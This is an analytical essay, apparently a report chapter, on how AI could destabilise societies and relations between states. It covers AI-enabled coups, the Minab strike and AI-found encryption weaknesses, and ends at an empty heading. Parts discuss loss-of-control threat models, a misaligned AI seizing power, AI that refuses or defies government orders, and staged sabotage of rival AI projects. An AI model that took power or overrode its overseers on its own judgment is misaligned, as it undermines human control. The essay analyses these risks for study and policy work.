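Suppose 100 copies of one AI model replaced the officers, and the model had a 5% chance of refusing the order. The copies would all decide alike, so the chance that nobody refuses would be 95%. Real officers influence one another and many coups have succeeded, so 0.6% is far too low for a real army. Even so, the copies would offer much less protection than human officers.

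Better engineering can increase this danger. Disobedience would normally count as a failure in a safety case for an armed robot, so cutting the refusal rate from 5% to 0.1% would count as an improvement. The same change would raise the chance of the coup going ahead to 99.9%. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* concluded that if an AI took over a country on someone's instructions and then handed that person the power, alignment would seem to be working. The commenter added that such a coup could make it easier for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, since the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it.

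*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* favours giving AI good character, but argues that it would be a mistake to rely on this to make military AI refuse unlawful orders. A model working on a classified system has information about only a small part of what is going on, and it cannot go home and read the news as a soldier can. Armed forces will want predictable systems and will press developers for models that refuse less. A model free to decide when to defy the government would also hold political power that voters had not given it.

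The essay instead proposes giving legislatures, courts, journalists and citizens powerful AI so that they can keep up with the executive. An AI monitor can read so many documents that officials could not hide wrongdoing among them. Staff can also erase the monitor's memory afterwards, which makes it easier to give it access to secrets. Monitors would help only while the government still allows them access, so legislators would need to secure that access before a crisis.

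Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and buying critical systems from several suppliers. In the example, splitting the 100 posts among five independent models that each refuse 5% of the time would lower the plotter's chance of success only from 95% to 77%. If each model refused half the time, the chance would fall to 3%. Having several suppliers therefore helps much more if their models are likely to refuse.

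No AI-enabled coup has taken place, so the argument is based on reasoning about incentives and on the history of coups. It also depends on AI replacing most of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a plotter needs, and armed forces are far from that level of automation.

### Persuasion and shared knowledge

Voters also need to know what their government is doing, and to agree on enough facts to act together. They get this shared knowledge from journalists, teachers, scientists and one another. AI could weaken it if people turn to chatbots for news, advice and company. Human sources would then lose their audience and income, and fewer independent sources would remain to correct mistakes. Whoever controls the chatbots would gain influence over what people believe.

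Kulveit and colleagues add an argument from cultural evolution. Until now, every idea has needed people to spread it. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. If AI systems write, select and pass on a large share of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without that limit. It could also spread too fast for people to learn to resist it in the way they slowly learned to recognise spam.

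Of the ways AI could disrupt a society from within, persuasion is the easiest for researchers to test. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as persuasive as content written by people. In the largest study so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and measured how much people's opinions changed.

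Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. These gains are relative, so a 51% gain would take a model that moved opinion by 8 points on a 100-point scale to about 12 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The most effective models persuaded mainly by presenting a lot of information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A campaign could therefore gain influence by training a chatbot to persuade, even without the most advanced model.

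One objection is that participants in an experiment have agreed to listen, whereas people ignore most political messages in daily life. This is a good reason to doubt that AI-written advertisements will swing elections. It applies less to chatbots, whose users start the conversation and often want advice.

Persuasive AI can also spread true beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. The technology can therefore strengthen or damage shared knowledge, depending on what developers and their customers want it to do, which gives those who control widely used chatbots power over what people believe.

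A society can lose some of its knowledge even if nobody is trying to persuade anyone. SIEPR describes a study in which less skilled Kenyan entrepreneurs earned lower revenues and profits with an AI assistant than without one, because they tended to follow generic advice that didn't suit their businesses. In another study, AI improved the stories of weaker writers but made the stories more alike. Scientists who adopted AI tools published more papers, but adoption narrowed the range of topics scientists studied and reduced how much they engaged with one another's work. In the last two cases, individual users benefited but the group lost variety, which may make it slower to notice a shared mistake.

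These studies measure opinions, profits or publications over a limited time. None of them shows that AI has weakened trust in courts, elections or the press, which the larger argument requires. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a government tried to prevent such damage by regulating what chatbots tell people, it would gain power over how citizens understand the world, including how they judge the government.

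### The case for slow change

All three arguments depend on the assumption that AI will spread through society faster than institutions can adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products. Adoption is particularly slow where mistakes are dangerous. They studied about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals had good reason to be cautious about a newer product, Epic's sepsis prediction tool. It did well in the company's own tests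 but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having recognised the sepsis.

Organisations also need time to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, electricity had little measurable effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Similarly, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

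The need for real-world experience slows AI further. A program called AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning required driving on real roads with people on them. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace. High test scores are also a poor guide to usefulness. A model can pass the bar exam by recalling legal knowledge without being able to judge which strategy suits a client.

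Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once a machine can do a task, the task becomes cheap and people move on to work that machines cannot yet do. Even if AI eventually did everything people do today, there might still be new work for them. Their argument concerns the time between a discovery and its use, so it does not require AI research to slow down. They recommend societal resilience, a society's ability to absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, as the main defence against catastrophic risks.

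### What has happened since

Much of the economic evidence since 2025 fits this account. According to SIEPR, about 20% of American firms use AI by the Census Bureau's measure, and most of them use it only occasionally or for only one or two functions. Only 5% of firms in the Census data report any effect on employment, and as many report gains as losses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period has not ended, but by the summer of 2026 the data showed no job losses or unemployment on that scale.

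Other evidence suggests that slow change can speed up. Household surveys find that over 40% of employed Americans now use AI at work, and every measure of adoption by firms is rising fast. The employment gap for young workers grew by four points in under a year. Self-driving cars, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples of slow progress, took two decades to arrive, but Waymo's fleet then grew nearly sixfold in about a year and a half. Displaced drivers in a given city may have only that period of rapid growth to adapt. Safety still limited the expansion, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Waymo paused its freeway rides because of problems around construction zones.

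Gradual change also helps only if institutions use the time well. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI may spread gradually but still expect it to disempower people, because companies and governments would have strong incentives at every stage to replace a few more of them. The dispute is therefore about institutions' incentives as well as the pace of change. An employer or ministry with thirty years to adapt could use that time to build protections for workers and citizens, or to become less dependent on them.

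### When smaller harms add up

Slow change can also endanger societies if they fail to recover from one harm before the next arrives. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability weaken a society until it is destroyed by a shock it could once have survived. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies accumulative risk as unintentional and spread across many AI systems. Fixing any one system would therefore do little, and much of the prevention would involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs.

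A simple model with invented numbers shows how the harms could combine. Suppose a society can absorb any shock up to size 10, and the chance of a shock larger than x in a given year is 1/x². It then has a 1% chance each year of a shock it cannot absorb. Five separate harms each reduce its capacity by a tenth, to

10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9,

and the yearly chance of disaster rises to 1/5.9² ≈ 2.9%. Each harm raised the risk by less than a quarter, so no single one would have looked like an emergency, but together they nearly tripled it. If institutions had restored the lost capacity after each harm, the risk would have returned to 1% every time.

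In this model, the outcome depends on whether a society repairs itself faster than new harms arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to leave enough time for repair. Kasirzadeh's argument is most worrying where harms also slow repair, for instance if people who no longer trust the news cannot agree on what needs fixing.

Critics have questioned how well such scenarios explain what would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The damage might stop building up if progress stalled, or if voters forced governments to restrict AI after the first serious harms. The accumulative account is also hard to test, because almost any bad news about AI can seem to confirm it. A fairer test would check whether particular institutions recover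 after each setback. For example, it could check whether graduates shut out of one occupation soon find comparable work in another.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that if very advanced AI turns out badly, the most likely reason is a "hot mess" of many causes. The remedies for those causes can conflict. Restricting powerful models to the government and a few trusted companies makes it harder for terrorists to misuse them, but exclusive access could also help the government or those companies seize power. Governments might slow adoption to gain time to fix problems, but each will hesitate if it fears that rival states will press ahead.

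## How AI could destabilise relations between states

Fear of falling behind a rival can lead two states to a result that neither wants, even if neither is hostile or careless.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states are developing powerful AI, and each must decide whether to keep its safety checks or cut them to move faster. If only one state cuts its checks, it gains a lead worth 4 points (the numbers here are invented) and the other state loses 4. If both cut them, neither gets ahead. Each state that cuts its checks also creates a 2% chance of an accident in which each state would lose 100 points, which is an average loss of 2 points per state.

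| | B keeps its checks | B cuts its checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its checks** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −6, B: 2 |
| **A cuts its checks** | A: 2, B: −6 | A: −4, B: −4 |

A does better by cutting its checks whether B keeps its own (2 instead of 0) or cuts them (−4 instead of −6). B faces the same choice, so both cut and each end up with −4, although both would prefer 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to keep the checks does not solve it, because each state would gain by breaking the promise.

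Two states will both keep their safety checks if both fear accidents enough. Cutting checks improves a state's position by 4 points, but the expected loss is 100 points times the chance of an accident, so a state will cut whenever it thinks that chance is below 4%. Above 4%, it does better to keep its checks whatever the other state does. If A estimates the chance at 6% and B at 2%, only B cuts, and A falls behind while remaining exposed to B's accidents.

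A bigger prize makes states accept more risk. If the lead were worth 40 points, each state would cut its checks at any risk below 40%. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival, and compares this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton set a far lower limit for the first atomic bomb, accepting at most a three-in-a-million chance that it would ignite the atmosphere.

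Verification can also change the outcome. Suppose A has a chance q of detecting that B has cut its checks, early enough to cut its own and cancel B's lead. Cheating then brings B 2 points if A misses it and −4 if A detects it, for an average of

2 × (1 − q) − 4 × q = 2 − 6q.

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once A can detect more than a third of violations. If the lead were worth 40 points, A would have to detect more than 90% of them, so verification has to be more reliable when a lead is worth more. Even with good verification, a state will still cut if it expects its rival to cut regardless. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development partly because nobody can yet verify one and armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt.

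The game leaves out a lot, including the companies that build most AI. The lead gained by cutting checks may also be worth less than it is in the game, since an army gains little from AI it cannot rely on. If it were worth only 1 point, both states would keep their checks and there would be no dilemma.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that cannot inspect a rival's AI project might threaten to sabotage it instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (now Meta's AI chief) argue that this threat already exists and could keep the peace. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A rival that built it might lose control of it, which would endanger every state, or keep control and be able to dominate the others. A state that sees such a project coming therefore has reason to sabotage it, and the rival, knowing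 this, has less reason to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A state could escalate its sabotage of a rival's AI project in steps. Spies would first learn about the project. Insiders might then tamper with the training data, or hackers might make the chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly. If this did not work, the state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then fire missiles at the building itself, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Protecting a project from these attacks would be hard. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

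Deterrence works best when both sides know what will trigger a response, but with AI the trigger is unclear. The use of a nuclear weapon is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in many small steps. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. Laboratories may reach that point gradually, since their models already do part of the research. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk, so the state has to guess at its rivals' judgement.

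States would also have trouble seeing what their rivals are doing. In a hypothetical case, a rival has 100 large data centres, one of which houses a dangerous project. Spies have a 90% chance of recognising that one, but they wrongly suspect 5% of the other 99. On average they flag 0.9 dangerous sites and about 5 harmless ones, so only about 15% of flagged sites are dangerous. A state that attacked every flagged site would mostly hit ordinary businesses and would still have a 10% chance of missing its target.

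Secret sabotage can also be hard to distinguish from an accidental failure. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. If a state mistakes sabotage for a software bug, it misses the warning. It may also mistake a bug for sabotage and retaliate against a rival that did nothing.

The risk of escalation is greater than the nuclear comparison suggests. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires a state to strike first, in peacetime, based on a prediction, whereas under mutual assured destruction a state retaliates after an attack. An attack on a power station that supplies a data centre may also cut off nearby homes, and the other side could see it as the start of a war. The threat to strike may also not be credible. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling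 China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not go ahead, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They list setting thresholds and watching rival projects among the problems with no purely technical solution. Their remedies include agreeing in advance on what each step of sabotage means, building data centres far from cities, and letting AI systems inspect sites and report only whether the sites comply. They do not expect the standoff to last decades, and hope fear of sabotage will lead states to accept inspections. This is the more plausible part of the proposal, because inspections would reduce both false alarms and the incentive to race.

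### Maven and the strike on Minab

People deciding whether to sabotage or retaliate need accurate information and time to think, and AI that supports military decisions can affect both. Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, helps American forces use large amounts of intelligence to choose targets. The United States used it in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

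On the first day, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives a death toll of more than 150, including at least 123 children. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the American air strike was a war crime. No court has ruled on that allegation.

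The US government has not published its own account of the Iran school strike. An investigation began in March, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post). In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described pressure from Congress to release the results. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026).

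The public therefore knows about the causes from the press. Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review, who blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's partisan newsletter overstated this account by summarising it under a headline that the Pentagon blames AI. The officials named AI as one of several causes, and they were describing an unreleased review. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

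If the officials are right about the data, a better algorithm might not have prevented the strike, because even a program that reads old records correctly can be wrong about what stands at a site now. A human analyst with the same records could make the same mistake, but one who spends hours on a target has more chance to notice that the records are old. Officials cited by Bloomberg said the military had relied on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. According to Erfan, the office responsible for protecting civilians had also lost much of its staff.

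The role of human supervision is still disputed. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. This is an informed opinion rather than a finding, and it is compatible with Bloomberg's report, because a person can approve a target without checking it properly. Investigators would need to establish how long the reviewer had to decide, what information they saw, and whether they could easily have refused.

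The speed of the war may have made careful review harder. Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If each target needed two hours of an analyst's time, reviewing 1,000 in a day would take 250 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If 1% of targets were wrong, raising the pace from 100 strikes a day to 1,000 would also raise the number of wrong targets hit each day from one to ten. No public evidence shows how long anyone spent reviewing the school in Minab, so the link between speed and this strike remains unproven.

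The race game also applies to how quickly states make military decisions. A force that reviews each target for two hours may fear losing to one that takes two minutes, so both may cut their reviews. They would then make more mistakes and have less time to find out whether an enemy's strike on a school or border post was deliberate before responding.

### The weaknesses in encryption

Research with no military purpose can also affect relations between states. Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and government secrets by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that internet users rely on. These are flaws in the mathematics itself,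 so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

The discovery became public on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption. This newer kind of encryption uses different mathematics and should withstand future quantum computers. On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

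Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to that work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then said the two were separate, and that the undisclosed discovery affected algorithms in use today. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The British agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels.

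Such a discovery is both a danger and an opportunity for a government, which could use the weakness to read a rival's secrets or warn everyone so that they can protect themselves. But rivals could also learn from a warning where to look. According to the NSA advisory quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. If a diplomat sends a message in 2029 that must stay secret until 2039, a rival that records it and can break the encryption by 2035 can read it four years too early, even if the diplomat's ministry switched to better encryption in 2030.

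The discovery also led to a dispute over whether to pause such research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that at least three companies had told the government they were progressing faster than they had expected in the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs to* (Barrett, 2026) reported the agency's later denial that it is slowing AI. In their joint statement, the two companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

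Chinese work gives that argument some support. Researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposed Chinese encryption standards, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). American laboratories are therefore not alone in using AI this way. But the proposals were experimental and some had faults in their software, so the result does not show that Chinese models could break encryption that has survived decades of attack. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that in September China's state security chief, Chen Yixin, named models from Anthropic and OpenAI as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

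A government can reduce this danger by replacing its own encryption. Unlike the states in the race game, it does not need its rival's agreement. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. An American executive order moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish converting their systems in the first half of 2027. Replacement cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded, so both governments still have reason to suspect each other.

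### What the United States and China said about human control

China and the United States have begun to discuss these dangers. At a White House summit in September 2026, President Xi Jinping called for AI to stay "under human control" while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel could let one state explain an accident before the other retaliates.

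Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, described a narrower agreement, that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, and noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

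The difference is hard to settle because no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). A rule that a human must be "involved" could also require very little. If Petraeus is right about Minab, that strike would have complied with it. A stronger rule, which neither government has published, would have to say how much time and information the person needs and how each state could check that the other was following it.

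## How long-term effects can be studied in advance

No country has yet lost most of its income tax revenue to automation, and no two states have gone to war over an AI project, so researchers who want to prepare for such events have no past cases to study. A carmaker can stage a blackout at a test site and repeat it until its cars handle it safely. Researchers can't stage these events in the same way, because the trial would involve a whole society and nobody could undo the damage if it went badly.

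Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Researchers try to ease the dilemma by using a substitute for the trial they lack, such as expert opinion, an older technology or a simulated population. Each method tends to fail where its substitute differs from what it stands in for.

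### Threat models and scenarios

A causal threat model breaks a feared outcome into the steps that would have to come before it. The analyst starts with the harm and works backward, and each step is a possible place to intervene.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the non-profit Apollo Research, built such a model for loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They took 12 scenarios from the literature and plotted each by its severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt, using economic damage as a rough proxy. Their model starts from a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a disaster. A catalyst, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, then sets the disaster off. Since nobody can rule out every malfunction, the researchers recommend limiting AI systems'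 access, for example by giving a system only the permissions its task requires.

Stix and colleagues gave no probabilities, and any such figures would be very sensitive to the guess made for each step. Suppose a disaster requires five steps. An analyst who gives each step a 60% chance, once the earlier ones have happened, gets 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% for the whole chain. One who gives each step 80% gets 33%, about four times as much, though neither guess looks unreasonable for a single step. Slow and diffuse harms are also hard to handle this way. Stix and colleagues left out the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear because it was too uncertain for their method.

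A scenario exercise adds dates, people and decisions to the chain. Officials and company staff might act out an imagined crisis and come away with a list of decisions that nobody was ready to make. These exercises are good at exposing links between systems. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. An exercise limited to airport managers could easily have missed that. But the organisers choose the plot, and a vivid story can seem more likely than it is.

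Researchers can score a written scenario if it contains concrete predictions. *AI 2027* is a detailed story of how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on the story's quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, two years of the story would take about three years. The score mostly measures how fast AI improves, so it is weak evidence on whether the story's political events would follow.

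### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters answer questions that have a deadline and a clear way to settle the answer, so others can check the forecasts later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. The table compares some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
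|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

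The forecasters were fairly accurate about most test scores but much less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost double what they expected, and public concern was less than a third of what they expected. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. Epoch AI also suggests that good data on real-world effects was scarcer, and recommends collecting more. Neither revenue nor public concern is a measure of harm. The survey question closest to measuring harm was whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of how much its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons. The median forecaster put the chance at 30%, and OpenAI raised the rating.

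A larger exercise, a 2022 forecasting tournament, gives more reason for caution. It brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and removing carbon dioxide from the air.

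Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. They would do badly in a disruption, because a disruption breaks the trend.

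The most accurate forecasters in the tournament did not agree about dangers to humanity by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risks were all close to zero, so a government cannot settle the argument about extinction by asking the forecasters who did best on short-run questions.

Nobody can score longer-range forecasts of social effects yet. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts expected that if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks, the share of American adults in the labour force would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Most of the scored forecasts concern the pace of AI progress, so they do little to settle that disagreement.

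### Choosing a precedent

Historical comparison uses an earlier technology or shock to estimate how large, fast or harmful a new one might be. The estimate depends heavily on the case chosen. A comparison with electricity suggests that AI will take decades to change how people work, while a comparison with oil wealth suggests that governments may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need.

Experts do not agree on which precedent fits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with earlier changes. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture, and 11% to the rise of humans. Studying only electrification would therefore mean preparing for a future that these experts consider less likely than not.

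Comparisons with past events are more reliable when they concern only one part of a disruption. Someone who loses a job at 50 has to pay the rent and find other work, whether the employer replaced them with software or moved abroad. Governments can therefore learn about benefits and retraining from earlier factory closures, even if those closures are a poor guide to how many jobs AI will replace.

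### Simulations with AI agents

Researchers can use simulation to run the repeated trials that history doesn't allow. They write the rules of a small world, give AI agents roles in it, and run it many times while changing one thing at a time. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) used this method to study what happens when people send their own agents to compete for something scarce. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario, with up to five models.

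- Researchers share an overnight allowance for using an AI model, which is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers each want to add a correction to shared software before a deadline, but the testing machines cannot check every correction in time.
- Urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic, which must move routine appointments to fit them in.
- A group orders food or books a trip together, and one member has a special request, such as eating early because of medication.

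In every setting, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, even though the separate agents could message one another. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

| Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Value of research jobs completed, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Value of software corrections merged, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
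| Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the group orders, a single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as a team did.

The causes varied. When researchers shared an allowance, many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, someone almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid before receiving it.

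The remedies did not transfer well between settings. Adding a lead agent helped greatly with the shared allowance, but in the group orders, letting only a lead agent pay worked about as well as rerunning a failed order. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, compared with 46% for a rerun. At the clinic, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' score to 95.3%, above the single agent's.

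These findings apply most directly to places where people already delegate to agents that share a budget or a calendar, and are weaker evidence about whole societies. Each run started afresh, so the agents could not build trust or a reputation over years, as people do. The agents missed messages partly because of how the researchers' software delivered them. The researchers also compared the agents with a single agent that receives everyone's requests, and no economy has one. A society that created such an agent might coordinate better, but whoever controlled it would hold great power.

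Another experiment tested whether AI agents can stand in for people. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents based on two other model families shifted the same way but did not lock onto one road.

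When Ezaki and colleagues mixed agents with people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. Neither a simulation containing only agents nor the group average of 71 minutes would have shown this difference. Planners who simulate a population with one company's model may therefore mistake that model's tendencies for human behaviour.

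### Measuring resilience before a shock

Researchers who cannot predict a shock can still ask how well a society would withstand one. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, adapt methods from disaster planning to do this for AI. They begin with vulnerability, the background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services. They then consider what the society can do about a shock:

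- **Coping capacity** is the resources and systems that let a society absorb a shock, respond to it and recover in its immediate aftermath, such as emergency services.
- **Adaptive capacity** is the policies and other measures that reduce risks or prepare for them over the medium to long term, such as training more security specialists.
- **Transformative capacity** is the ability to change institutions in a lasting way, when returning to the old arrangement would be a mistake.

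Gandhi and colleagues count transformative capacity as part of adaptive capacity. This keeps the framework simple but can hide a conflict, because measures that help people cope often preserve what transformation would replace. For instance, a subsidy that keeps call centres open helps a town through a bad year but may delay its workers' move into other jobs.

To choose indicators, analysts first describe how they think a harm would happen, then look for a measurable proxy for each cause. For cyberattacks, Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating a country's supply of security professionals from the number of people there who use GitHub, a site for sharing software. This figure is easy to obtain, but most programmers are not security specialists. Other data can come from official statistics, or from questionnaires for officials and outside experts. Analysts can then combine the results into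 a score or a label such as "high readiness".

In a trial assessment of Australia's resilience, Gandhi and colleagues did not produce a combined score. They had no agreed standard of adequate resilience to compare the country with, and many of their sources were rankings, which show only whether Australia did better than its neighbours. They also found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. Even so, they identified gaps that the government could fix, including medical stockpiles, screening of orders for dangerous materials, and security practices in its own agencies.

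### How the weights change the result

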